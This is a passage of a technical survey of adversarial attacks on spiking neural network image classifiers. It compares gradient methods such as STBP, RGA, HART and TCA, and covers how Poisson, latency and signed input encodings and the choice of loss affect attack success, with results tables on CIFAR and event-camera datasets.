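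In the paper's tests at 2/255, Square Attack, a black-box method that uses only the network's output scores, succeeded on 44.8% of images for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, compared with 10.7% for PDSG. The paper attributes this gap to the network having been trained specifically against PGD at that budget. If the 44.8% figure is right, the white-box attack missed many adversarial examples. But the figure is hard to interpret, because Square Attack succeeded on only 29.8% of images for the undefended ResNet-18, and it would be odd for adversarial training to make a network easier to attack.

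PDSG takes longer because the attacker has to compute the standard deviations. A PGD attack on one CIFAR-10 image took 3.2 seconds with PDSG and 2.2 seconds with the training surrogate.

PDSG did less well in later tests by Wang and colleagues, who used APGD to attack eight adversarially trained networks, four each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did worse than the training surrogate on all eight, by between 2.9 and 6.6 percentage points, and also worse than HART. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-9, PDSG succeeded 67.6% of the time, the training surrogate 72.4%, HART 77.4%, and Wang and colleagues' own adaptive surrogate 84.0%.

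The ResNet-18 on which PDSG did well was adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs with a budget of 8/255. The neurons in the two papers also scale their input differently, which changes the spread of the membrane potentials. PDSG's advantage over the training surrogate therefore depends on the network.

Wang and colleagues also criticise PDSG for measuring the spread of potentials over a whole batch of images. An image's gradient then depends partly on the other images in the batch, and the surrogate gradient's width may not suit an image with unusual potentials.

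## Attacks that simplify the gradient over time

STBP computes a separate gradient for every time step and follows each neuron's potential from one step to the next. Some attacks leave out part of this calculation, based on the assumption that a spiking classifier carries most of its information in firing rates (each neuron's number of spikes divided by T). If so, an attacker can replace the step-by-step gradient with an average for each neuron, which takes less computation and may be more reliable.

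### Does the order of spikes matter?

Bu and colleagues tested this assumption by randomly shuffling the timing of each neuron's output spikes before passing them to the next layer. This preserves the number of spikes but removes any information in their timing. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs. The CIFAR-10 networks were all VGG-11.

| Data | Training | T | β | Reset | Normal accuracy | Shuffled accuracy |
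|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Converted | 16 | 1.0 | Soft | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 8 | 1.0 | Soft | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 8 | 1.0 | Hard | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 8 | 0.9 | Hard | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 8 | 0.5 | Hard | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Direct | 10 | 0.9 | Hard | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most one point, and even the event-camera network lost only 1.6 points. Bu and colleagues conclude that firing rates carry most of the information in these networks.

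Yu, Liu and colleagues repeated the test in *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation* (2024), with similar results. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points when run over two time steps and none over six. A CIFAR10-DVS network lost 1.8 points. However, they had trained these networks with rate-based gradients, so some tolerance of shuffling was to be expected.

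The shuffling test measures average accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it could miss images whose classification depends on spike order, especially if shuffling corrects some errors while causing others. An attacker works close to the boundary between two labels, where a small difference in timing is more likely to matter.

### Rate gradient approximation

*SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) described the simplest rate-based gradient, backward pass through rate (BPTR). It replaces a neuron's behaviour over time with a constant slope of 1/T, so a neuron that fires often gets the same slope as one that never fires.

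Ding and colleagues tested BPTR on an undefended VGG-11 that ran for eight time steps on CIFAR-10. FGSM reduced accuracy to 10.6% with BPTR, 12.8% with STBP, and 54.3% with a gradient from a conventional copy of the network. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.10% with BPTR and 0.04% with STBP. The researchers suggest that STBP's timing information helps multi-step attacks, but the PGD difference is too small to be good evidence.

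Rate gradient approximation (RGA), an attack by Bu and colleagues, uses a slope that depends on I, the neuron's average input per time step. In the backward pass, the attacker multiplies the gradient by this slope at each neuron and by the weights between layers. To find the slope, we need to know how a neuron's firing rate r depends on I.

**IF neurons.** An IF neuron with a soft reset receives a total input of T·I. Each spike removes θ, and the rest remains in the membrane potential at the end. If the neuron starts at zero, then

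r = I/θ − (final potential after any reset)/(θT)

For a constant input I between 0 and θ, the final potential also lies between 0 and θ, so the rate is within 1/T of I/θ. A neuron with a negative input never fires, and one with an input above θ fires at every step. The slope of this curve is therefore 1/θ between 0 and θ, and zero elsewhere.

In a real network, the input varies over time. Bu and colleagues found that many neurons with an average input above θ would wrongly get a slope of zero. They therefore stretch the rising part of the curve to cover average inputs from 0 to 2θ, with a slope of 1/(2θ).

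**LIF neurons.** With a constant input, the potential before the first spike is

Uₜ = I·(1 − βᵗ)/(1 − β)

This approaches I/(1 − β), so the neuron never fires if I is below (1 − β)θ. Otherwise, it fires when the potential reaches θ. If the reset takes it back to zero, it then fires every n steps, where n is

log(1 − (1 − β)θ/I) / log β, rounded up

and the rate is 1/n. For the neuron in the first worked example, with β = 0.9, θ = 1 and I = 0.5, the formula gives 2.12. Rounding up gives n = 3, which matches its first spike at step 3.

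This curve is a poor source of gradients. Rounding turns it into a staircase with flat steps, and without rounding its slope is infinite where firing begins. Bu and colleagues replace it with two straight lines, which have these slopes:

| Average input | Slope of the rate |
|---|---|
| From 0 to (1 − β)θ | 0.2 |
| From (1 − β)θ to 2θ | (1 − 0.2(1 − β)θ) / ((1 + β)θ) |
| Below 0 or above 2θ | 0 |

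With θ = 1 and β = 0.9, the slope is 0.2 up to an input of 0.1 and about 0.52 from there to 2. The values 0.2 and 2θ are chosen for smoothing and are not properties of the neuron. With β = 1, the slope in the table is the same as for an IF neuron.

In the earlier example with neurons A and B, RGA gives both neurons a slope of 0.5, so FGSM correctly lowers A's pixel and raises B's. RGA avoids the vanishing gradient of the narrow surrogate because it uses only each neuron's average input.

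The time-extended version of RGA, which simulates more steps than the target network uses, also helps slightly without Poisson encoding. On a directly encoded VGG-11 with T = 8 and β = 1, doubling the steps raised RGA's success rate with FGSM from 93.7% to 94.7%. Doubling the steps did not help STBP, whose success rate went from 86.3% to 86.1%.

### RGA against STBP

The next table gives white-box success rates on directly encoded images, with eight time steps and a budget of 8/255. PGD took five steps.

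| Network and data | β | FGSM, STBP | FGSM, RGA | PGD, STBP | PGD, RGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 86.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 89.9% | 94.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 84.2% | 92.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 92.9% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 85.7% | 92.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

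RGA was clearly better with FGSM. With PGD, both methods fooled these undefended networks almost every time.

RGA's success also varied less with the leak. Sharmin and colleagues had reported that a small spiking network was more robust with LIF neurons than with IF neurons. Bu and colleagues tested this on VGG-11 with six values of β from 0.5 to 1. For comparison, they ran FGSM on a quantised conventional network, whose activations can take only a limited set of values. STBP's success rate fluctuated around FGSM's rate on the conventional network, while RGA's was higher at every leak value. Bu and colleagues conclude that spiking networks with LIF neurons are no more robust than conventional networks. The test used only FGSM, but it shows that an apparent effect of the leak can come from the attack's gradient.

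Part of RGA's advantage comes from a weak baseline, because the STBP attack used the same surrogate as training. In *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) tuned the surrogate's width for STBP on the VGG-11 with β = 1. This raised FGSM's success rate from 86.3% to 90.4% and removed more than half of RGA's lead.

RGA's lead also depends on the network and the perturbation budget. In Hao and colleagues' tests at 2/255, RGA did slightly worse than STBP on VGG-11. In the earlier PGD results from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, RGA did worse than STBP on an undefended ResNet-18, beat it on an adversarially trained one, and failed almost completely on an ImageNet transformer.

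### What an average leaves out

Hao and colleagues give an example in which the average input does not determine the rate. An IF neuron with threshold 1 and a soft reset receives 1.5 at three steps and −0.5 at three others, so its average input is 0.5. We can work out what happens if it fires whenever its potential reaches 1:

| Order of inputs | Spikes in six steps |
|---|---|
| Alternating, starting with 1.5 | 3 |
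| All positive inputs first | 4 |
| All negative inputs first | 2 |

RGA assigns the neuron the same slope in all three cases, because it sees only the average.

For a neuron with threshold 1, Hao and colleagues write the rate as

r = I − [v_T + (1 − β)(v₁ + … + v_T₋₁)]/T

where vₜ is the potential left after any reset at step t. The bracket contains the potential left at the end plus everything that leaked away during the run. An IF neuron loses nothing through leakage, so if its final potential stays bounded, this term shrinks towards zero in long runs. With a leak, it may not.

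They measure how much timing information a layer retains as follows:

1. Group the neurons by average input.
2. For each neuron, divide the rate by the average input.
3. Calculate the variance of this ratio within each group.
4. Average the variances, weighting each group by its share of the neurons.

The result is zero if the average input fully determines the rate. For the three cases above, the ratios are 1, 1.33 and 0.67, and the variance is about 0.07.

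Hao and colleagues do not calculate this measure from real networks. Instead, they assume that potentials are uniformly distributed and derive how it should change. For a given average input and spread of potentials, it is proportional to

((T − 1)(1 − β)² + 1)/T²

With β = 1, going from four steps to eight cuts this to a quarter. With eight steps, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by 2.75. The final formula in their proof is unreliable because it integrates 1/x² across zero, where the integral diverges, but the trend does not depend on that step.

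They also tested the trend indirectly by running an attack that uses only firing rates and interpreting a low success rate as a sign that the network retained timing information. With FGSM on CIFAR-10 and eight time steps, this attack succeeded 92.6% of the time at β = 1 and 88.3% at β = 0.5. STBP's success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%, which supports their interpretation. On CIFAR10-DVS with ten steps, the rate attack's success rate fell from 74.5% to 51.2%, but STBP's also fell, from 77.0% to 59.1%. Much of the rate attack's drop may therefore have occurred only because the leakier network was harder to attack.

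### HART: averaging the gradient but keeping the potentials

Hao and colleagues' own attack, the hybrid adversarial attack based on rate and temporal information (HART), simplifies the backward pass but still uses the potential at each step:

1. Run the network normally.
2. Remove the links between time steps from the backward pass, both through the leftover potential and through the reset.
3. At each neuron, multiply the incoming gradient by the surrogate at each step, and average the results over time.
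4. Pass this average through the weights to the layer below, using the same value for every step.

The surrogate is a triangle centred on the threshold:

g(U) = max(0, γ − |U − θ|)/γ²

The attacker uses γ to choose how much timing information to keep. When γ is large, most potentials fall inside the triangle and neurons get similar slopes, as in RGA, while a small γ makes a neuron's slope depend more on how close its potential came to the threshold at particular steps.

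In the example with neurons A and B, γ = 1 gives total sensitivities of 2.8 and 2.6, so FGSM changes the pixels in the right direction. With γ = 0.15, no potential falls inside the triangle and the gradient vanishes, as it did for STBP with a narrow surrogate. The attacker therefore has to tune γ. Hao and colleagues recommend trying several evenly spaced values, because success tends to rise to a single peak and then fall as γ increases. The best value was smaller for the network with the stronger leak.

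HART also takes less computation than STBP. The incoming gradient is the same at every time step, so the attacker can add up the surrogate values during the forward pass and then do a single backward pass through the weights, as in a conventional network.

The table compares white-box success rates on networks with and without adversarial training. All the image networks were VGG-11 with β = 0.9.

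| Data and training | Attack | BPTR | STBP | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | FGSM | 88.4% | 89.9% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | FGSM | 41.8% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | PGD | 61.5% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | PGD | 72.0% | 86.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, standard, β = 1 | PGD | 87.1% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
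| CIFAR10-DVS, standard, β = 0.5 | PGD | 60.0% | 71.1% | 62.1% | 74.1% |

The results on adversarially trained networks are the most informative, because PGD's success rate on them was not close to 100%. On these networks, both purely rate-based methods did worse than STBP with PGD, and BPTR trailed STBP by at least about 15 points. HART kept its lead when ten-step PGD was restarted five times and an attack counted as successful if any run fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 88.1%, compared with 84.7% for STBP and 81.0% for RGA.

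Surrogate tuning explains only part of HART's advantage. On the undefended VGG-11 with β = 1, FGSM succeeded 96.2% of the time with HART, compared with 90.4% for STBP with a tuned surrogate. This suggests that removing the temporal links can improve the gradient, perhaps because surrogate errors no longer accumulate from step to step.

HART did not always outperform STBP. With PGD at 2/255 on the same network, HART's success rate was 65.3% and STBP's was 65.6%. With β = 0.5, the rates were 78.3% for HART and 66.3% for STBP. Wang and colleagues also note that HART's derivation covers only one neuron model.

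Researchers still use rate-based attacks to test defences. *MPD-SGR* uses BPTR alongside STBP, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* runs RGA with ten-step PGD on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These are useful extra tests, but Hao and colleagues' results show that testing with only BPTR or RGA can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Updating the attack during the run

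In *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) remove temporal links mainly to save time. They want an attack to finish within 33 milliseconds, the time between frames in 30-frames-per-second video.

In the first experiment, FGSM attacked CIFAR-10 networks using gradients from STBP, with the links between time steps removed from the backward pass. The final success rate was about the same as with the links. The attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for the whole run to finish before computing a useful gradient.

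The timestep-compressed attack (TCA) divides the run into windows of one or more steps:

1. Run the network for one window and compute the cross-entropy loss from that window's output.
2. Backpropagate within the window only, and update the image without exceeding the budget.
3. Add the loss to a running total. If the total reaches a chosen threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise, continue with the altered image in the next window.

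TCA can beat ordinary FGSM even though each of its gradients covers less time. Kang and colleagues call the improvement counter-intuitive, but TCA also updates the image more often. With eight time steps and one-step windows, it can change the image eight times, while FGSM changes it once.

The stopping rule lets the attacker spend less time on easy images. Those that failed in the first window were often visually ambiguous, with small objects or poor contrast. A high loss does not guarantee that the label has flipped, so a low loss threshold saves time but may stop the attack before the label flips.

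TCA also replaces the starting potentials in each run. These normally begin at zero, so few spikes reach the output in the first steps and the gradients are poor. For each class, Kang and colleagues optimise an artificial image in advance so that the potentials it produces after two steps resemble those from real inputs and already push the output away from the correct class. The attacker loads these potentials before computing the first gradient.

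The attack needs restricted starting potentials to work well. In a test on VGG-11 with STBP and a single one-step window, it succeeded only 14.8% of the time with unrestricted potentials. Restricting them to between 0.2 and 0.5 raised the success rate to 87.8%, and using a two-step window raised it to 92.2%.

TCA reduced attack time by up to 56.6% in white-box tests at the same success rate, and by up to 57.1% in black-box tests. The largest white-box reduction was with STBP on a CIFAR-10 VGG-11. On CIFAR-100, the VGG-11 results were only comparable to those of existing attacks. The researchers limited PGD to two iterations to keep the comparison fast, so the results don't show that TCA matches a long PGD attack. They also tested only undefended networks, where a rough gradient is often good enough.

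### When firing rates are enough

Yu and colleagues show that a rate gradient matches STBP's average gradient over time if, at each neuron, the gradient from later layers is uncorrelated over time with the neuron's sensitivity to its input. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages. In a ResNet-18 trained with STBP on CIFAR-100, the measured correlations were typically around 0.00001, and the two methods' weight gradients were closely aligned in direction. The match was better with six time steps than with four. If the condition holds only approximately, the bound on the error grows with the square of the number of layers.

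This result supports using rate gradients to attack directly encoded images, where the attacker needs only the sum of the gradients over time, which is T times their average. But matching STBP does not guarantee a good attack, because STBP's gradient depends on the surrogate.

Short runs can cause errors even with direct encoding. In the earlier example with neuron C, raising the shared pixel gives B an extra spike within four steps and C none, so the attacker should raise it. RGA lowers it because it gives both neurons a slope of 0.5 and the pixel has a larger weight to C. Over a thousand steps, lowering the pixel would be correct, because raising it would increase C's rate more than B's.

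The limits are clearest for event data, where an attacker can change each time slice separately. HART gives the same gradient to every frame, so it cannot show which frame to alter. Hao and colleagues therefore also tried averaging HART's gradient with STBP's on event data and used whichever version worked better. In their tests on CIFAR10-DVS, RGA fell short of STBP by 9 points with the stronger leak and 3.5 points with the weaker one, as one would expect if leaky neurons retain more timing information.

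A rate gradient does not help an attacker who only moves spikes in time, because the gradient is the same at every time step and moving a spike therefore appears to change nothing. However, Dikmen's tests on a speech classifier showed that moving a single event count can change a label. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) uses such timing changes to attack event-driven networks.

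## How the input encoding and the readout change the attack

A surrogate gradient lets the attacker backpropagate through the hidden layers. The attacker also needs a derivative for the encoder, which turns pixels into the first layer's input, and a loss that suits the readout.

### Direct encoding

Direct encoding needs no approximation. The gradient for a pixel is the sum g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T, where gₜ is the gradient for the input at step t. However, the attacker must apply the same change at every step. If g₁ is 3 and g₂, g₃ and g₄ are −1 each, the sum is zero and FGSM does not change the pixel, although an attacker who could alter each step separately would change it at all four.

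### Poisson encoding

With Poisson encoding, the attacker can treat the random encoder as the identity in the backward pass (a straight-through estimator), as Bu and colleagues do. The input gradient is then again the sum of the gₜ.

Sharmin and colleagues (2020) derived the same gradient differently. They assumed that the spike train's average over time equals the image, and treated the first layer's potential as this average convolved with the layer's weights. They then convolved the summed gradient at that potential with the same weights, rotated by 180 degrees, to obtain the gradient with respect to the image.

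A gradient passes back through a convolution using the rotated kernel. In a 3-by-3 kernel, for example, the left-hand weight connects a pixel to the neuron on its right.

Sharmin and colleagues leave the reset out of their formula for the potential. For an IF neuron with a soft reset, the final potential is T times the weighted average input, minus θ for every spike fired. They assume that the derivative of the subtracted term is negligible. This can't be true for a neuron that fires often, because its potential would then grow without limit. But dropping the derivative amounts to blocking the reset path in the backward pass, which many STBP implementations do anyway. Bu and colleagues note that their treatment of the encoder is mathematically equivalent to that of Sharmin and colleagues and produces the same adversarial examples.

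### How much the noise hides

A pixel with brightness 0.5 sends 8 spikes on average over T = 16 time steps, with a standard deviation of 2. Changing its brightness by 8/255 shifts the average by only 0.5 spikes, which is too small to distinguish from random variation in a single run.

The attack can still work because it changes many pixels at once. If a neuron has n such inputs with weights of equal size, and the attacker moves each one in the direction that helps the attack, the effect grows with n but the noise grows only with √n. The effect exceeds the noise above about 16 inputs. A first-layer neuron with a 3-by-3 kernel on a colour image has 27 inputs, so the effect is about 1.3 times the noise. The ratio will be smaller in practice because no single change to the image is best for every neuron.

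The noise also affects the gradient, since the input spikes determine the potentials and therefore the surrogate's values. Suppose that, across random draws, the gradient for a pixel has a mean equal to a quarter of its standard deviation. A gradient from one draw then has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging ten draws reduces this to 21%, and averaging 100 to 0.6%. Each draw requires a forward and a backward pass.

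In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) tested averaging on networks that ran for four steps. Both the attack and the prediction used the network's average output over ten encodings. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.1%, while accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 fell from 38.9% to 33.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD stayed at 18.5%, and under FGSM it rose from 22.2% to 26.5%. Because the attack and the prediction changed together, we can't tell how much the better gradient contributed to these results.

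### Is Poisson encoding more robust?

Sharmin and colleagues argued that spiking networks are inherently robust, partly because of Poisson encoding. They compared three versions of each network: a conventional network, a converted spiking network that used 2,500 time steps, and a converted network trained further with surrogate gradients, using 100 time steps for VGG5 and 200 for the others, with β = 0.99. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255. PGD used seven iterations.

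| Network and data | Attack | Conventional | Converted | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | None | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| | FGSM | 10.4% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| | PGD | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | None | 88.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| | FGSM | 28.9% | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| | PGD | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | None | 67.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| | FGSM | 17.1% | 10.5% | 15.5% |
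| | PGD | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

These results only weakly support the claim. PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 8.5% or less, and on CIFAR-100 the conventional network did best. The researchers rely mainly on black-box tests, which used images crafted on a separate conventional network to attack all three versions. In those tests, the spiking network with further training beat the conventional one by 0.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

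Their findings about time steps and leak also come from black-box attacks. Cutting the number of steps in VGG5 from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under FGSM by about 5 points but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 87.5%. They explain that a short run limits each pixel to a few coarse values, which can hide a small change, while a long run averages out this effect. Converted networks showed little change between 300 and 2,000 steps, as this explanation predicts. Rounding the pixels to four brightness levels before encoding raised a converted network's accuracy under attack from about 21% to about 28%.

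In white-box tests by Mukhoty and colleagues, accuracy under PGD also fell with more time steps, from 38.9% at T = 4 to 30.7% at T = 10, although clean accuracy rose. But their attack took its gradient from a single draw, and that gradient is noisier with fewer time steps, so some of the apparent robustness at T = 4 may come from a weaker attack.

Sharmin and colleagues found that increasing the leak by lowering β to 0.95 raised accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points. They attribute this to leaky neurons firing less often for the same input. They also passed a clean and an attacked image through single neurons. A conventional activation preserved the size of the difference between the two images, but an LIF neuron halved it, from 0.6 to 0.3. This comparison would be more informative if it also showed how much the image itself shrank. Bu and colleagues found no advantage from the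 leak in white-box tests on a deeper network with direct encoding.

### When five steps do worse than one

Bu and colleagues attacked a VGG-11 that used Poisson encoding and 16 time steps. It classified 86.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They ran PGD for five steps of 2/255 and limited the total perturbation to 8/255.

| Encoding | Gradient | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | STBP | 55.0% | 51.9% |
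| Poisson | RGA | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Direct | STBP | 85.3% | 99.4% |
| Direct | RGA | 92.4% | 99.8% |

PGD beat FGSM with direct encoding, as usual, but did slightly worse than FGSM with Poisson encoding. The Poisson result means that PGD missed adversarial images within the budget, not that the network resists multi-step attacks, because PGD can reach any image that FGSM can.

Noisy gradients are an obvious possible cause of PGD's weaker result. If each gradient sign is wrong 40% of the time, FGSM, which moves every pixel by 8/255, moves them an average of 1.6/255 in the helpful direction. PGD's five steps partly cancel out, and its average helpful movement is about 1.9/255. In this simple model, noise can remove most of PGD's usual advantage but does not put it behind FGSM. FGSM's wrong moves are larger, so they add more random disturbance to the image, which may explain the rest. Chance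 may also contribute. If the test used all 10,000 images, the 0.9-point gap for RGA is close to sampling error, but the 3.1-point gap for STBP is not.

In other tests, PGD worked well on Poisson inputs. It reduced the accuracy of Sharmin and colleagues' VGG5 to 3.8%, compared with 15.0% for FGSM. Mukhoty and colleagues' four-step CIFAR-10 network kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD and 44.8% under FGSM. The low success rates in Bu and colleagues' test are therefore better read as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

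A better test would average the gradient over many draws at every step, run for more steps, and try each altered image on many fresh encodings. The evaluator should also measure the error rate on unaltered images, because an image that the network labels correctly on nine runs out of ten will count as a successful attack 10% of the time even without an attack.

The best gradient for an attack may also depend on the setup. RGA was slightly better than STBP in Bu and colleagues' test, but Mukhoty and colleagues found that STBP was better than BPTR, the simpler rate-based gradient. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD was 38.9% with STBP and 54.9% with BPTR.

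### Signed rate encoding

Mukhoty and colleagues try to make the network more accurate by reducing the encoder's noise. Noise is greatest for a pixel at 0.5, so they subtract the average brightness of the training images, which moves many pixels closer to zero. The encoder sends the resulting negative values as negative spikes. For example, a value of −0.3 gives −1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The average output still equals the input, so the attacker can use the same straight-through gradient.

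With a mean of 0.4, signed encoding changes a pixel of 0.5 to 0.1. Over 16 steps, the standard deviation of the spike total falls from 2 to 1.2, while a change of 8/255 in the pixel still shifts the total by 0.5. But a black pixel, which has no noise under ordinary rate encoding, becomes −0.4 and therefore noisy, so the overall reduction in noise is modest on some data. Two independent encodings of the same CIFAR-10 image differ, on average, in 994 of 3,072 entries per step with ordinary rate encoding and 942 with signed encoding. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the figure falls from 1,107 to 830.

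Signed encoding raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.8% to 82.1% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 38.9% to 36.9%. One would expect this drop if noise had been weakening the attack.

The same paper introduces the sparse encoding attack (SEA) for an attacker who can edit the spikes after encoding. It works as follows for ordinary rate encoding:

1. Compute the gradient for every entry of the spike train.
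2. List the allowed changes that should raise the loss: adding a spike where the gradient is positive, and deleting one where it is negative.
3. At each time step, make the k changes with the largest gradients.

This choice would be optimal if the loss were linear in the spikes. It needs one backward pass, whereas the 2018 greedy search had to try every change separately. With signed encoding, the attacker can also turn a −1 into a 1, which counts as one change but has twice the effect of turning a 0 into a 1.

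On the standard CIFAR-10 network with ordinary rate encoding, SEA reduced accuracy to 44.3% with 10 changes per step and to 28.7% with 20. Mukhoty and colleagues treat 10 changes as comparable to an image budget of 8/255. Their formula compares two independent encodings and counts how many more entries differ after the attack. By that measure, changing a pixel from 0.5 has no effect, although it changes the number of spikes. If both encodings use the same random numbers, moving every value by 8/255 flips about 96 entries per step. The image attacker can't choose which entries flip, so neither 10 nor 96 is a fair conversion between the two budgets.

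They also used SEA for adversarial training, and the results with signed encoding need care:

| Data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SEA, 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| SVHN | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 58.5% |

A competent attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker could leave the input unchanged, yet the paper presents these figures as superior robustness. The attack uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the network has probably learned to recognise the label from the pattern of changes. Results under a different attack, PGD, are more believable. The SEA-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.2% for one trained on FGSM. When the attack and the prediction used ten encodings, both networks kept 45.2%.

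### Latency encoding

Latency encoding has no random noise, but it rounds. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, give the spike time as (1 − x)T. To number 16 steps from 1 to 16, we can use

t = 1 + 15(1 − x), rounded to the nearest step

so that a white pixel fires at step 1 and a black one at step 16. A change of 8/255 then moves the spike by 0.47 of a step. Since spikes can only move by whole steps, about 47% of pixels move by one step if brightness is evenly spread, and the other 53% do not change at all.

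A white-box attacker can work out which pixels' spikes will shift to a different time step within the perturbation budget. A pixel with value 0.60 fires at step 7 and would have to rise by 8.5/255 to fire at step 6, which is just outside the budget. A pixel with value 0.62 also fires at step 7, but a rise of 4/255 is enough to make it fire at step 6.

The straight-through gradient is wrong here, because changing the pixel moves a spike and never adds one. If every gₜ were −1, their sum would tell the attacker to darken the pixel, yet moving the spike would make no difference. The attacker can instead compare neighbouring steps:

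- Firing one step earlier changes the loss by about gₜ₋₁ − gₜ.
- Firing one step later changes it by about gₜ₊₁ − gₜ.

For example, suppose the pixel fires at step 7, and g₆, g₇ and g₈ are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Firing one step earlier raises the loss by 0.2 and firing one step later lowers it by 0.3, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. If both moves would lower the loss, the attacker should leave the pixel unchanged.

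Ding and colleagues also designed an encoding called Rate-Syn, in which a pixel starts firing at its latency-coded time t and continues until the end of the run. Brightening the pixel enough adds a spike at t−1, which changes the loss by about gₜ₋₁. Darkening it enough removes the spike at t, which changes the loss by about −gₜ.

### Choosing a loss for the readout

For a most-spikes readout, attackers usually divide each output neuron's spike count by T, apply softmax to the resulting rates, and compute the cross-entropy loss. Because the rates lie between 0 and 1, the loss with ten classes can range only from about 1.46 to 3.24. Even if the correct neuron fires at every step and the others stay silent, the correct class gets a probability of only 23%.

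Raw counts cause the opposite problem. If the correct neuron has 20 spikes and nine rivals have none, its probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would reduce the correct neuron's spikes then becomes zero, so the attack can only try to make the rivals fire more.

A spike count can stop responding to small changes in an output neuron's input. For example, a neuron with threshold 1 and a hard reset that receives an input of 3 at every step fires every time, and its input has to fall by about two thirds before it loses a single spike. A rectangular surrogate of width 1 centred on the threshold is zero for potentials above 1.5, so the gradient through this neuron is zero.

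A readout that uses the output neurons' accumulated potentials, like the one in Sharmin and colleagues' networks, avoids this ceiling. These neurons don't need a spike function, so the gradient through the last layer is exact.

For a first-spike readout, Ding and colleagues apply the softmax to the first-spike times and use the cross-entropy. The times need a minus sign so that an earlier spike gives a higher score. The attacker can delay the correct neuron's first spike or make a rival's earlier, and later spikes don't affect the loss. A silent neuron has no spike time, so the attacker has to assign it one, such as T + 1, and its score then stays constant until it fires.

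A margin loss solves the softmax problems. It is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one:

L = max(zⱼ for j ≠ y) − z_y

The margin loss has a gradient of +1 for the strongest rival's score and −1 for the correct class's score, however large the lead. Croce and Hein's set of attacks includes a scaled version that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With spike counts, three classes can easily tie for first place, and the attacker would then divide by zero.

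A margin loss can't help if the output neurons have stopped responding, because the gradient vanishes between the scores and the input. The attacker can restore the gradient, for instance with a wider surrogate gradient function, or compute the margin from the output neurons' membrane potentials and check the predicted label with the real readout.

### The trap region

*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* found that attacks on networks trained with cross-entropy can get stuck because the input gradient is zero. On N-MNIST, an event-camera version of the handwritten digits, the gradient was zero at the start of the attack for 256 of 500 inputs, compared with 130 for a network trained with mean squared error. The paper's attack makes random changes to the input when the gradient is zero, but in the cross-entropy network these often failed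 to restore it. The paper calls the area where the attack gets stuck a "trap" region.

Targeted attacks suffered most. These are the success rates before any remedy:

| Data | Mean squared error, untargeted | Mean squared error, targeted | Cross-entropy, untargeted | Cross-entropy, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 97.4% | 99.4% | 90.1% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 86.4% | 100% | 83.0% |
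| MNIST | 91.3% | 55.3% | 93.2% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 40.5% |

As the attack went on, the penultimate layer fired less and less in the network trained with mean squared error. In the network trained with cross-entropy, its spike count rose and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that this extra firing creates the trap.

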